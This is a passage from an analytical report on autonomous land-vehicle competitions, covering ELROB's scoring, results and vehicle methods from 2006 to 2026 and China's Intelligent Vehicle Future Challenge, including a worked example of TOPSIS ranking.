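Vehicles may use any satellite positioning signal that is free to everyone, but not paid correction services. The organisers warn that reception may fail along the route and that satellite positioning alone will not be enough. Dust and smoke may also block the cameras' view.

Teams also cannot count on a continuous broadband radio link between the control station and the vehicle. Antennas may not rise more than 2.5 metres above the ground, and nobody allocates frequencies, so teams have to sort out interference themselves. These conditions are hardest on tele-operated vehicles, whose operators need live pictures to steer, so the set-up favours vehicles that can drive themselves even before scoring begins.

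#### Two people and a moving course

Each team's operator and technical assistant get no table, chair or electricity at the start. They must have the vehicle ready within five minutes and be prepared to wait another 30 minutes. At the start signal, the assistant sets off with the vehicle while the operator stays at the control station.

The operator and the assistant may not talk to each other directly. If the operator wants the assistant to free a stuck vehicle, the request goes through an official. Without a request, the assistant may touch the vehicle only in an emergency and only after halting it. Any other contact ends the run. Officials can also end the run if the vehicle makes no progress for more than five minutes, behaves dangerously, or needs too many emergency stops. The team may apply for another attempt if there is a free slot.

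Officials place obstacles on the route and move them between runs, so one vehicle may meet a dead end where the previous one had an open road. Moving the obstacles is realistic and prevents teams from learning the course by watching others. However, vehicles in the same task then drive slightly different courses, so some of the difference between their scores may come from the obstacles.

### What the judges measure

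The judges record these quantities for every run that they have not aborted:

- **Runtime:** the time from receiving the mission data to handing in the results, up to the limit for the task.
- **Operator's interaction time:** the time during which the operator controls the vehicle or otherwise deals with the system.
- **Technician's interaction time:** the same for the technical assistant, beyond walking with the vehicle and working the emergency stop.
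- **Distance:** progress along the best possible track.
- **Emergency stops:** how often anyone triggers one.
- **Objects found:** correct and false reports of hazard plates like those on lorries that carry dangerous goods. A correct report gives the position to within 5 metres, and a photograph must show every digit.

The judges also note whether the team delivered a map and a log of the route. Because they don't need access to the vehicle's software, they can compare a university's prototype with a company's closed product.

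Interaction time starts when someone interacts with the vehicle, the operator's console or any device connected to them, and ends when that interaction is over. Typing in a waypoint and loading the mission data by hand both count. In supervised autonomous mode, the operator may watch, and only active control counts as interaction. In fully autonomous mode, watching a video stream also counts, even if the operator never touches a control. In tele-operated mode, the judges don't measure interaction time because it equals the runtime by definition.

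In a hypothetical 30-minute run, an operator spends 1 minute loading data, 10 minutes watching the camera and 2 minutes steering.

| Declared mode | What counts | Interaction time | Share of runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous | Loading, watching and steering | 13 min | 43% |
| Supervised autonomous | Loading and steering | 3 min | 10% |
| Tele-operated | The whole run | 30 min | 100% |

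The same behaviour gives three different results, so interaction times are comparable only within a mode. The rules forbid watching in fully autonomous mode yet specify how to time it, so presumably a glance at the screen adds to the team's recorded time but does not end its run.

The draft is less specific than earlier scoring sheets. It sets no weights for these measures, stating only that help from the technical assistant counts for much more than an emergency stop, and it leaves the choice of winners to the jury.

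### How the reward for autonomy changed

In 2007 the organisers penalised tele-operation by counting time twice. They added the time for manual interventions to the time on the course, so a vehicle under manual control throughout got double its real time. The sheet admitted that this was a penalty and urged teams to "go autonomous". The score was:

score = 1,000,000 × n + 1,000,000 − 100 × ⌊T / 5⌋ + bonus points

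Here n is the number of hazard plates found, T is the combined time in minutes, and the brackets mean rounding down. A vehicle that drives itself for 30 minutes loses 600 points for time, while a tele-operated vehicle that takes equally long loses 1,200 because its time is doubled to a T of 60. Each additional plate adds a million points, so driving autonomously could affect the ranking only among vehicles that had found the same number of plates. An operator who could spot more plates while steering therefore had good reason to keep doing so.

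Two years later autonomy came first. The 2009 sheet from FGAN-FKIE, as the institute was then called, divides the time spent on interventions by the running time. It then compares each team's ratio with the lowest ratio in the field:

autonomy factor = lowest ratio / own ratio

The first scoring factor was autonomy, which compared the share of the run in which each team intervened with that of the team that intervened least. If the best team intervened for 10% of its run, it scored 1, a team at 20% scored 0.5, and a fully tele-operated vehicle scored 0.1. The second factor was average speed for the convoy and navigation tasks, and the number of turns at the camps for the mule task. A third factor rewarded the mule with the shortest distance per round trip. The organisers weighted the factors so that autonomy counted at least as much as either of the others.

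The formula fails if a vehicle needs no intervention. The lowest ratio is then zero, so every team that needed help gets zero and the best team's own factor is zero divided by zero. The rules drafted in 2010 made this less likely by starting the clock when the team received its data, since loading the data by hand would already count as interaction. But they introduced a similar problem in navigation, where the result was average speed divided by the square of the remaining distance. A vehicle that stopped 2 km short got a quarter of the result of an equally fast one that stopped 1 km short, and for a vehicle that arrived, the formula divides by zero. The judges must have had some way around this.

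Both schemes also scored each team relative to its best rival that day, so the same performance could earn more against a weaker field.

By 2016 the organisers had switched to fixed points. In the mule task at that year's event in Eggendorf, Austria, a vehicle earned 300 points for leaving the start in fully autonomous mode, 200 in supervised autonomous mode and 100 under tele-operation. The teach-in earned a bonus of 900, 600 or 300 points for the same three modes. Autonomy now raised the points awarded for the driving itself, whereas it had previously been a tie-breaker or a separate factor.

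### The 2016 mule task, added up

ELROB's published tables give scores for six teams in this task. MuCAR won with 4,180 points in supervised autonomous mode. Smart Military Vehicles, also supervised, came second with 2,765. ARTOR, the only fully autonomous vehicle with a score, came third with 2,492. ARTOR's team came from the Autonomous Systems Lab at ETH Zurich, according to ELROB's *Team Information*. MuCAR's team had been part of the joint team behind AnnieWAY, the car that froze at a traffic circle in the Urban Challenge.

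| Item | MuCAR (supervised) | ARTOR (fully autonomous) | MuCAR's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left the start | 200 | 300 | −100 |
| Reached the turning point | 200 | 300 | −100 |
| Camps reached while shuttling | 1,500 | 1,200 | +300 |
| Hazard plates located | 600 | 0 | +600 |
| Pictures of plates in the results | 200 | 0 | +200 |
| Pictures of plates sent live | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of correct reports | 100 | 0 | +100 |
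| Live position and video | 100 | 0 | +100 |
| Number of interventions | −200 | −175 | −25 |
| Duration of interventions | −120 | −33 | −87 |
| Teach-in behind a person | 600 | 900 | −300 |
| New route after a change | 700 | 0 | +700 |
| Heavy payload | 300 | 0 | +300 |
| **Total** | **4,180** | **2,492** | **+1,688** |

ARTOR led MuCAR on the basic task by 2,492 points to 2,180, counting only the start, the turning point, the shuttling, the teach-in and the penalties. It led because its mode earned it 500 points more than MuCAR for the same three steps of starting, following the guide and reaching the turning point. MuCAR scored more for the shuttling despite its lower mode. The table gives only points, and MuCAR's 1,500 for shuttling is not a multiple of the 200 that a supervised vehicle got for other steps, so one cannot work out how many trips either vehicle made.

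MuCAR beat ARTOR by 1,688 points because it scored 2,000 on items where ARTOR scored nothing: 900 for the hazard plates, 700 for finding a new way after the organisers had changed the course, 300 for the heavy payload and 100 for live position and video. Without the points for the plates and the new route, MuCAR would still have won by 88 points, but losing the points for either of the other two items as well would have put it behind ARTOR.

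It seems reasonable to reward the new route and the payload, since both matter a great deal to anyone who wants a robot to carry supplies. Finding hazard plates has little to do with that job. Interventions, by contrast, hardly affected the ranking. The judges penalised both their number and their duration, but MuCAR lost only 320 points and ARTOR only 208.

The tele-operated vehicle of active ROBOTICX ranked last with 317 points and did not reach the turning point. It earned 300 of those points for a teach-in that it did not complete.

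Each team's total comes from its best run, which favours teams that got more attempts. MuCAR and ARTOR did best on their first runs, and Austrian Technology was the only one of the six teams to do better on its second.

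## What the European Land-Robot Trial found, 2006 to 2026

Over ELROB's twenty years, driverless vehicles became much better at following a human-driven vehicle. They improved less at navigating on their own, especially in woodland, where a judge watched them struggle in 2010 and the jury again reported serious difficulties in 2026. Teams were still steering their casualty-recovery robots by remote control in 2024.

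The organisers rank each task separately, so no event has an overall winner. The table gives the winners of the three driving tasks.

| Year | Navigation | Convoy | Mule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | No ranking | – | – |
| 2007 | University of Siegen | – | – |
| 2008 | – | University of Hannover | University of Kaiserslautern |
| 2009 | MuCAR (Munich) | – | University of Hannover |
| 2010 | University of Siegen | – | University of Hannover |
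| 2011 | Fraunhofer FKIE | – | Fraunhofer FKIE |
| 2012 | – | ARTOR | Fraunhofer FKIE |
| 2014 | – | – | Robotics Inventions |
| 2016 | – | MuCAR | MuCAR |
| 2018 | – | MuCAR | Rheinmetall |
| 2022 | – | Not listed | Tedusar (Graz) |
| 2024 | – | InterRoC (Rheinmetall) | Diehl Defence |
| 2026 | – | InterRoC (Rheinmetall) | Diehl Defence |

ELROB's page for 2022 lists the entrants but no results. Graz University of Technology's *Winner of the ELROB in category MULE* reports that a student team won the mule category that year.

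Up to 2012 the winners were universities and research institutes, although ARTOR also had the defence company RUAG as a partner. Since 2018 the arms manufacturers Rheinmetall and Diehl have won most of the driving tasks.

### The first four trials

The 2006 trial at Hammelburg in Germany suited remote-controlled robots better than self-driving ones. According to ELROB, the cross-country route was at most 1,000 metres long, with slopes of up to 40 degrees. Teams could walk it beforehand and record GPS positions, and the organisers set out coloured markers for operators to recognise on camera. The organisers published no ranking because the participating companies had objected to a contest. *MERLIN successfully participates at ELROB 2006* (2006), from the University of Würzburg, reports that the university's Outdoor MERLIN was the only robot under 20 kg to get through both the cross-country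 and the urban course.

The navigation task of 2007, at Monte Ceneri in Switzerland, was a real test of self-driving, with about 5 km of route and only a few inexact GPS points. Siegen won it, but the fastest car, MuCAR-3, does not appear in ELROB's ranking. MuCAR-3 was a converted Volkswagen Touareg from the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, whose earlier vehicles had driven on German motorways as early as 1987. *LIDAR-based Perception for Offroad Navigation*, by Himmelsbach, von Hundelshausen and Wünsche, gives its time as 31 minutes, against 85 for the next participant. If both covered the full 5 km, MuCAR-3 averaged nearly 10 km/h and the other vehicle 3.5 km/h.

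That year's scoring formula may explain the omission, because it weighted hazard plates far more heavily than speed. MuCAR-3's 54-minute lead was worth only 1,100 points, before any time was added for interventions, and the car needed a person to intervene at junctions.

ELROB added convoy and mule tasks in 2008. Few robots could cover a long distance in the dark that year. In ELROB's results, Hannover was the only team ranked on a 3,000-metre night reconnaissance route, while three teams were ranked on a 500-metre route. In 2009 MuCAR won autonomous navigation, ahead of Hannover and Kaiserslautern, according to ELROB. Hannover came first or second in every driving task from 2007 to 2009.

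### How MuCAR-3 chose its path

In March 2007 the MuCAR-3 team was working on software that would detect kerbs, group them into possible roads and track those roads. By June the team had realised that the software would not be ready for the August trial, so it looked for the simplest method that would let a car drive safely over unknown ground. It came up with a fan of imaginary feelers in front of the car, which it called tentacles.

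The software first divided the ground around the car into a grid. A lidar on the roof measured the height of many points in each cell, and the cell's value was the difference between the highest and the lowest. Flat asphalt scored close to zero, and a kerb or a rock scored more.

Over this grid the software laid 81 arcs, each starting at the car's rear axle and corresponding to one steering angle. It had 16 such sets for speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second (the team's slides say 12), with tighter curves at low speeds. The limit came from the sideways force in a bend. At speed v, a car whose sideways acceleration may not exceed a can drive no curve with a radius smaller than:

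r = v² / a

With an invented limit of 2 metres per second squared on sideways acceleration, the smallest turning radius is 8 metres at 4 metres per second and 50 metres at 10 metres per second.

Next, the software looked for obstacles. It divided each arc into short sections, counted the obstacle cells close to each section, and slid a window five sections long outwards from the car. It registered an obstacle only when the window contained more than two such cells, so one stray reading could not block an arc. Then it compared the distance to the obstacle with the distance the car needed to stop:

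d = v² / (2b) + s

Here b is a comfortable rate of braking and s is a safety margin. At 6 metres per second, with braking of 1.5 metres per second squared and a margin of 3 metres, the car needs 15 metres. It therefore keeps an arc with an obstacle 20 metres away as a candidate and rejects one with an obstacle 10 metres away.

The software gave each remaining arc three values between 0 and 1, for its clearance from obstacles, the flatness of the ground and its agreement with a given route. It took their weighted sum, using weights the team had chosen, and chose the arc with the lowest total. In this invented example, the car reaches a fork where the waypoints lead up a gravel track, and all the weights are 1.

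| Arc | Clearance | Flatness | Route | Total without route | Total with route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on, along asphalt | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | **0.2** | 1.1 |
| Left, up the gravel track | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 | **0.8** |

At ELROB 2007 the team did not use the route, so the car headed for the flattest ground instead of following its GPS points. This probably explains the interventions at junctions, where the flattest branch was not necessarily the right one.

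The software chose an arc ten times a second, so the car drove only the first part of each one. To keep the car from swerving between two almost equally good arcs, the software could favour the one most like its last choice. If every arc was blocked, the car took the one with the most distant obstacle and stopped before hitting it.

The method needs no map and does not have to recognize objects, which made it quick to build but also limits it. Tall grass and rocks both produce a large height difference, so the grid alone cannot show that a car could drive through the grass. Himmelsbach and colleagues regarded the tentacles as the lowest layer of a larger system, a safeguard for when recognition fails. The team improved the tentacles for the Urban Challenge later that year and built them into AnnieWAY. In *Autonomous Off-Road Navigation for MuCAR-3*, Himmelsbach, Luettel and colleagues (2011)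 describe further extensions and advise great care with global maps where GPS is noisy or absent.

### A forest at night, and the years to 2014

Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, was a judge at the 2010 trial in Hammelburg. He spent a couple of hours there watching two team members, one steering his robot from a distance and the other following an autonomous robot's progress on a laptop. According to his *Real-world robotics reality check* (Winfield, 2010), the robots had an hour to cover several kilometres of forest track in the dark, with four GPS waypoints and an outdated, inaccurate map. Nobody had practised on the route. When an obstacle blocked the way, the robot had to go back to the last fork and try another track.

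Winfield found Hannover's vehicle, Hanna, deeply impressive, but observed that methods that worked in a laboratory or a university car park performed badly on a forest track. The tele-operated robots, which came from companies, did no better than the autonomous ones. He thought at first that tele-operation might be harder than autonomy, then decided it was fairer to say that neither could fully do the job.

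Surprisingly, a human driver gave no advantage. One likely reason is that camera pictures are poor at night, while a lidar supplies its own light. ELROB's results fit Winfield's account. Hannover won the "approach" part of the reconnaissance task at night, ahead of the companies BASE 10 and Telerob. Telerob, which makes remote-handling equipment, won the target-search part both by day and by night.

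The results from the next two years need some caution because FKIE, the organisers' own institute, won all four tasks in 2011, according to ELROB's page for that year, and three of five in 2012. Frank Schneider was among the judges both times, and FKIE's team may have known better than others what the tasks would require.

MuCAR came second in the convoy task and fourth in the mule task in 2012, according to ELROB. Driverless Future's *European robot trials showcase autonomous technology* described these results as weaker than its earlier ones and suggested that changes in the research team might be the cause. MuCAR won the autonomous navigation task at euRathlon 2013, a civilian contest for outdoor robots held in the Berchtesgaden Alps.

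The euRathlon course was a mountain trail in three stages, and robots had 45 minutes to climb it. The first stage was gently sloping gravel, the second was steeper and strewn with branches, and the third was narrow, steep and rocky. Robohub's *euRathlon 2013 land robotics competition* (2013) reports that many of the five finalists reached the end of the second stage despite heavy rain. It calls all the robots fully autonomous, but an operator walked with each one and could take control. Some did. Under ELROB's definitions, these were supervised autonomous runs.

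ELROB 2014, in Warsaw, had a mule task but no convoy task. The Polish team Robotics Inventions won. Science in Poland's *Poles and Germans on the podium of military robotics competition* (2014) reports that two teams from the Military University of Technology came second and third on their own campus. They may therefore have known the ground better than their rivals.

### Who was steering in 2016

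By 2016 a driverless vehicle could complete ELROB's convoy task without help. In ELROB's tables, MuCAR scored 7,066 points with no penalty for interventions, Smart Military Vehicles scored 5,508 after a small penalty, and Austrian Technology scored 1,078 after losing 722 points to interventions. All three drove in supervised autonomous mode. If every waypoint was worth the same, Smart Military Vehicles reached three-quarters as many as MuCAR, and Austrian Technology reached a quarter as many.

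No convoy team with a score ran fully autonomously, although that mode earned more points at the start in the mule task. MuCAR's car may not have needed watching, since nobody had to intervene, and a team running a full-size car near people has good reason to keep a safety driver on board. But the result does not show whether the car could have handled a problem with nobody there.

In the rescue task, every entry was tele-operated. Of the six teams that ran, two still attached the dummy by hand. In the building-exploration task, six of the eight scored robots were tele-operated. The only fully autonomous one, from the team IMM, earned the most points for its map but reported none of the objects it was supposed to find. It scored 1,050 points, against 3,100 for the tele-operated winner from Cobham. Autonomy had become normal in tasks that were mostly driving, but not in those that required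 searching or handling objects.

### Following a lead vehicle

MuCAR's 2018 convoy method was far more elaborate than the tentacles. In *ELROB 2018*, Ebert, Berthold and colleagues explain how MuCAR-3 followed MuCAR-4, a second car with a human driver. A safety driver sat in MuCAR-3 to monitor it.

Four systems tracked the lead car at once. A front lidar and a radar each came with its own tracking software. The third system removed ground points from the roof lidar's data, grouped the rest into objects and fitted a box around each. The fourth used a 3D model of that particular car, including its edges, corners and coloured or warm areas. It generated many possible positions and headings for the car, checked how well the model would match the sensor data for each, and kept the best.

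These systems detected many objects besides the leader, and their detections sometimes conflicted. A filter therefore matched the detections across systems and estimated the leader's position, heading and speed. It modeled the leader as moving like a car, which ruled out sideways jumps.

The planner then built a path close to the leader's, using curves that tighten or open steadily because a steering wheel takes time to turn. It set the speed to keep a following distance that depended on the convoy's speed.

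This method leaves the hardest decisions to the driver in front, who reads the map and picks ground that a car can cross. The follower has to stay on the same line. In the mule task the vehicle has a guide only once, so Ebert and colleagues had to add a detailed terrain map, a planner that aimed for a point about 25 metres ahead on the remembered route, and a search of a digital road map for another way if the route was blocked. The planner tolerated GPS errors because it did not have to reach its target point exactly. Unlike the tentacles, it also factored in the probability that a patch of ground was vegetation.

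Fraunhofer FKIE's *10. ELROB zeigt technologische Herausforderungen in der Militärrobotik auf* (2018) reports that all three convoy teams at the 2018 trial in Lens, Belgium, did very well on both paved and unpaved tracks. MuCAR won by driving the 2.5 km course, which included a tight bend, without intervention. The mule route was only 700 metres long, but difficult obstacles and frequent route changes pushed four of the seven teams to their limits. Rheinmetall won with the eight-wheeled Mission Master, on its first appearance at ELROB, and MuCAR came second.

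Results were worse in reconnaissance, where six teams had to map an area for troops about to enter a town. Four of them could not or would not leave the asphalt. The chief judge, Henrik Christensen, was surprised that some teams performed below a level already reached at earlier trials.

### Six kilometres in 2024

The convoy course at Trier in 2024 was more than twice as long as the one in 2018. It had dead ends, roadblocks, sharp turns, narrow passages and places with poor satellite reception. Fraunhofer FKIE's *Seventeen international teams deliver impressive performance in the European Land Robot Trial* describes the convoy as the task with the most progress, although only one team showed it could master the course.

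That team was Rheinmetall's InterRoC, with two army trucks. The company's own account, in EDR Magazine's *Artificial intelligence in convoy* (2024), reports eleven obstacles. The organisers also put a car into the convoy, and the truck behind had to slow down and drive around it. Under dense foliage the trucks covered most of the route without GPS. At one point the convoy broke up, and the team steered one truck remotely along a parallel path before making it the new leader. The run was a considerable achievement, but it involved some tele-operation, whereas MuCAR had completed its shorter course in 2018 without any intervention.

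InterRoC had come second in 2022, with an American driving system in place of Rheinmetall's. Outside the contest, a convoy of five trucks from the same project drove 1,051 km autonomously in two weeks of tests, according to EDR Magazine's *InterRoC research project*. The convoy could run for more than 75 minutes without manual intervention. These figures come from the company, but they are based on far more driving than a single 6 km run.

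Schneider judged that progress in the mule task was modest but that some teams had promising approaches. Diehl Defence won with its Ziesel. Diehl Defence's *ELROB* mentions tall vegetation, blocked paths and a lack of satellite positioning among the difficulties. In reconnaissance and rescue, remote control was still the way to do well, eight years after every rescue entry in Eggendorf had been tele-operated. Schneider praised solid performances by remote control. One team took 22 minutes to bring two dummies out of a dark tunnel with a tele-operated robot, and did not win.

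### The jury's verdict in 2026

A record 21 teams came to Thun in 2026, and InterRoC and Diehl won their tasks again. The jury noted substantial progress in autonomy, with sound approaches to navigation and object detection, but Fraunhofer FKIE reports that many systems had significant difficulties, particularly in woodland, in narrow passages and with moving obstacles. Schneider found no system that met all the requirements. He considered the vehicles mature and saw the weakness in the combination of vehicle, software and user interface.

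A system could fail to meet "all the requirements" and still be useful for many jobs, so the specific difficulties are more informative. A narrow passage leaves little room for errors in position, and trees can block satellite signals. Moving obstacles make a remembered route less useful, because a route that was clear on one trip may be blocked on the next.

### Harder tasks or slow progress

The organisers have attributed the repeated shortfall to both neglected research and harder tasks. In 2018 Schneider said that research was neglecting the problems of military robots, which he considered much harder than those of civilian self-driving, and that progress was often flat as a result. In 2024 he stressed that the mule task had become much more demanding. According to Fraunhofer FKIE, he and his colleagues have adapted the tasks for every trial and kept making them harder. For 2026 they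 planned to focus every task on combining ground vehicles with drones.

Harder courses explain much of the shortfall in the convoy task. The course grew from 2.5 km to 6 km and gained obstacles, yet a team still got through, which strongly suggests real progress. The evidence on the mule task is mixed because the organisers made the route more difficult but also much shorter between 2012 and 2026. Slow progress seems the better explanation for the rescue task, where teams still relied on tele-operation, and for the reconnaissance teams whose 2018 results were worse than earlier ones.

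Typical performance can also fall when a trial attracts many newcomers, even if the best vehicles have improved. Following returning teams can partly correct for this, but their rank still depends on which other teams enter.

To separate difficulty from progress, one would have to run an old vehicle on a new course. The change in results between two trials can then be split in two:

change = (new vehicle on new course − old vehicle on new course) + (old vehicle on new course − old vehicle on old course)

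The first bracket measures progress, and the second measures the change in difficulty. Suppose the best vehicle covered 80% of the course at an earlier trial and the best one now covers 70%. If the old vehicle would cover only 30% of the new course, vehicles have improved by 40 percentage points, while the harder course has lowered the result by 50. If the old vehicle would cover 65%, vehicles have improved by only 5 points. The published result falls by 10 points in both cases.

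ELROB's rankings compare only vehicles that ran at the same event, so they cannot supply the missing figure. Recordings from past trials could partly help, because a team can run old and new software on the same sensor data and compare what each detects. They cannot show how a vehicle would have got out of a dead end, since a recording does not change when the software makes a different choice.

A simpler solution would be to keep one course unchanged from trial to trial, with the obstacles in the same places. The next ELROB, in 2028, returns to the site in Eggendorf that hosted the trials of 2016 and 2022, so the organisers could set up one of the old mule routes there alongside the new one. MuCAR-3, which its team was still entering in 2026, could drive the old route with its old software, if the team has kept a working copy.

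## China's Intelligent Vehicle Future Challenge

The Intelligent Vehicle Future Challenge grew out of a research programme on how computers can interpret images and sound, which the National Natural Science Foundation of China supported from 2008 to 2017. The programme used driverless cars to test the results. Fei-Yue Wang (2017), in *AI and Intelligent Vehicles Future Challenge (IVFC) in China*, puts the funding at 190 million yuan, or about $32 million. That paid for the whole programme, so the cost of the contest itself is unclear.

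The first contest took place in Xi'an in June 2009 and was clearly modelled on the Urban Challenge. The twelfth was in 2020 and the thirteenth in 2023, so the organisers must have skipped 2021 and 2022. The fifteenth ended on 14 December 2025. As of early December 2026 there seem to be no reports of a sixteenth, but recent contests have all come late in the year.

Much of the evidence comes from people with a stake in the contest. Wang was general secretary of the Chinese Association of Automation, which now co-organises the contest. Zheng Nanning directed the research programme and was the contest's "chief commander" in 2013, according to The Nanjinger's *China's largest driverless vehicle racing held in Changshu*. He was also president of Xi'an Jiaotong University in 2011, according to Tang's *Robots in Disguise* (2011), and that university has since won the contest at least five times.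 Most reports of those wins come from the university's own news pages. Outsiders have little to check the judging against, whereas ELROB publishes its result tables, but none of this shows that the judging was unfair.

### From a closed course to underground car parks

The early tasks were simple. In 2009, cars had to get from start to finish without a collision, avoiding obstacles on a straight road and obeying a traffic light. Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2010), who entered a car from the Beijing Institute of Technology, report in *Autonomous driving of intelligent vehicle BIT in 2009 future challenge of China* that the teams did not know the course, which included U-turns. The organisers then made the roads more realistic, later added traffic, and eventually had the cars complete whole passenger trips.

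| Year | Teams | Course and tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 6 or 7 | Obstacles, U-turns and a traffic light |
| 2010 | 10 | Set scenarios on a proving ground |
| 2011 | 9 | Real roads in Inner Mongolia, with seven tests |
| 2012 | 12 | Inner Mongolia again, with roads, open areas without lanes, and changes of route |
| 2013 | 18 | 23 km of suburban and urban roads in Changshu |
| 2016 | 25 or 27 | About 12 km of express road and 3 km of urban road |
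| 2017 | 25 to 29 | Human-driven traffic, a mock toll station and loss of satellite signal |
| 2018 | 21 | Elevated expressway, urban and rural roads, parking |
| 2020 | – | Simulated passenger trips in city traffic |
| 2023 | – | Passenger trips above ground and in underground car parks |
| 2024 | 76 | Drives from public roads into unmapped parking areas |
| 2025 | 14 | Unexpected events, and robots among the traffic |

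Tang describes the 2011 event, at Ordos, as the first under real road conditions. The cars drove in pairs, and their tasks included identifying traffic signs, avoiding barriers and making a U-turn. China's goal for 2015 was non-stop driverless trips of 2,000 km on expressways and over 200 km in natural surroundings. The contest could not have tested these distances, since even the 2016 courses totaled only about 15 km.

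In 2013 the contest moved to Changshu, a city in Jiangsu province that became its permanent base. The organisers added an arch bridge, a ramp, and two features that the Urban Challenge had lacked, a tunnel and a school entrance. A tunnel tests whether a car can track its position without satellites, and a school entrance is a place where cars need to watch for pedestrians.

In 2017 the organisers added human-driven traffic, bringing in more than 20 experienced drivers from driving schools to overtake the driverless cars or drive slowly in front of them to force a lane change. In *The 2017 China Intelligent Vehicle Future Challenge*, Fei-Yue Wang told the journalist Wang Xueying (2017) that the test environment had previously contained only driverless vehicles. DARPA had put human drivers among the robots ten years earlier, but the drivers in Changshu were told to interfere with the driverless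 cars, which is closer to ordinary traffic than the careful professional driving at Victorville.

By 2020, cars in the contest had to work like taxis, picking up simulated passengers and taking them to set destinations in real urban traffic. Judges assessed how efficiently, continuously and safely they did so. Xi'an Jiaotong University's *XJTU's "Pioneer" unmanned vehicle wins championship in the 12th Future Challenge* (2020) reports that the university's car, Pioneer, won by completing five trips in the time allowed. Pioneer also used video from road-monitoring cameras, sent over a mobile network, to choose its routes, so its result partly reflects equipment outside the car.

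The contests since then have focused on the start and end of the journey. Xi'an Jiaotong University's *XJTU's unmanned intelligent vehicle wins championship* (2023) describes trips with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, some of them underground, where cars had to cope with poor visibility, complex lighting and disorderly traffic. Underground car parks also cut off satellite positioning. In 2024 the cars had to leave the public road and enter an enclosed residential or commercial parking area for which they had no map. The organisers encouraged teams to try large language models and other general AI systems. This makes sense where a car may have to work out its route from signs and barriers.

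The 2025 theme was "Advanced Autonomous Driving and Multi-Agent Embodied Interaction". According to Xinhua's *China's intelligent vehicle challenge explores multi-agent embodied interaction* (2025), the cars had to handle unexpected situations and share the road with new participants, such as humanoid and four-legged robots. The aim was to test "L4" driving, in which a car needs no human to take over within the conditions it was designed for.

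### Counting teams and titles

The number of teams often differs between sources. For 2009, Wang's slides list six, while *Milestones in Autonomous Driving and Intelligent Vehicles* (2023) lists seven, including the University of Parma in Italy. An international conference on intelligent vehicles met in Xi'an that year, so Parma may have been there as a guest.

The Nanjinger counts 18 vehicles in 2013, from ten-odd Chinese institutions and Seoul National University. A figure of 11 for that year could be a count of institutions rather than vehicles. Some counts may also include teams that did not take part. Xi'an Jiaotong University's *XJTU ranks first in "Future Challenge"* (2019) reports that the 2018 contest attracted 27 teams, of which 21 took part. The 29 teams in Wang's slides for 2017 may likewise include some that never started.

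The drop from 76 teams in 2024 to 14 in 2025 is so large that the two figures may not count the same events. Xi'an Jiaotong University's *XJTU's unmanned intelligent vehicle wins fifth consecutive championship* (2024) reports that Pioneer won the "real traffic environment challenge", which suggests that there were other challenges that year and that the 76 teams were spread across all of them.

The same article's title counts five wins, but in 2020 the university announced its fourth win in a row. That would mean it won every year from 2017 to 2020, and wins in 2023 and 2024 would bring the total to six. The total is five if the run began in 2018, so the two announcements seem inconsistent about who won in 2017.

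The 2012 winner was Fierce Lion 3, from the Chinese army's Military Transportation University, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Chinese-made unmanned vehicle passes freeway test* (2013). In a separate test, the car drove 114 km on a motorway in 85 minutes, averaging 80 km/h and passing slower traffic 33 times without human intervention. This test involved much more driving at speed than the contest did. In 2025, a team from the Guangzhou campus of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology won, finishing ahead of teams that included Xi'an Jiaotong University.

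The overall winner can still be weaker at some tasks. In 2018 Pioneer had the best total score and came first in driving through expressway roadworks and in parking, but third on rural roads.

### Scoring how well a car drives

Chinese researchers wanted scores to reflect the quality of the driving as well as whether a car finished. *Research on an Intelligent Behavior Evaluation System for Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2018) criticises DARPA for judging vehicles mainly on whether they completed their task and how long they took. Some teams in 2007 had avoided difficult manoeuvres by stopping until the road was clear. *The FUZZY-AHP evaluation method for unmanned ground vehicles* makes the same objection to task-based scoring in general, and argues that such cautious driving defeats the purpose of a contest. The criticism is slightly unfair to DARPA, whose officials did penalise excess delay.

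The Chinese contest judged cars on safety, smartness, smoothness and speed. To measure these qualities, researchers divided driving into smaller pieces. In Wang's slides, a scenario such as a drive through town consists of tasks such as dealing with traffic lights, and each task consists of basic functions. For traffic lights, these are detecting the light, identifying its state, and then braking or accelerating. If a car runs a red light, the judges can ask which of these functions failed.

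In *Task-specific performance evaluation of UGVs*, Huang and colleagues (2014) applied this approach to five vehicles from the 2012 contest. They considered four groups of tasks: perceiving the surroundings, driving on structured roads, driving in unstructured areas and replanning a route. They chose and weighted measures for each group, then combined them using two methods. One was fuzzy evaluation, which allows a performance to count as partly good and partly fair. The other was TOPSIS ("technique for order of preference by similarity to ideal solution").

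#### Ranking by distance from an ideal

TOPSIS deals with the problem that tasks and minutes have no common unit. In its standard form, it first divides each value by the length of its column and multiplies the result by a weight:

v = w × x / √(x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²)

Here x is one vehicle's value on a measure, x₁ to xₙ are the values of all n vehicles on that measure, and w is the weight. The method then constructs an imaginary ideal vehicle from the best value in each column and an imaginary worst vehicle from the worst. It computes each real vehicle's straight-line distance to the ideal, d⁺, and to the worst, d⁻. The score is:

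closeness = d⁻ / (d⁺ + d⁻)

Scores range from 0 for a vehicle that is worst on everything to 1 for one that is best on everything. Suppose three vehicles attempt a course on which tasks passed and time each have a weight of 0.5.

| Vehicle | Tasks passed | Minutes | v for tasks | v for time | d⁺ | d⁻ | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 28 | 0.320 | 0.202 | 0.058 | 0.245 | **0.81** |
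| B | 12 | 20 | 0.240 | 0.145 | 0.080 | 0.289 | **0.78** |
| C | 15 | 60 | 0.300 | 0.434 | 0.290 | 0.060 | **0.17** |

The ideal vehicle has 0.320 for tasks and 0.145 for time, since a lower time is better. Vehicle A passes the most tasks and is only 8 minutes slower than vehicle B, so it comes closest to the ideal and wins.

If C withdraws before the start and A and B drive exactly as before, B wins. Without C's 60 minutes, the time column is much shorter, so the 8 minutes between A and B count for more. A's closeness falls to 0.46 and B's to 0.54. C's entry therefore decides the winner, even though C is slow and has no chance of winning. ELROB's older formulas also scored teams relative to their rivals, but under them a third team could not so easily reverse the order of the other two. Fixed reference values, such as a set time limit, would remove the problem.

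#### Choosing the weights

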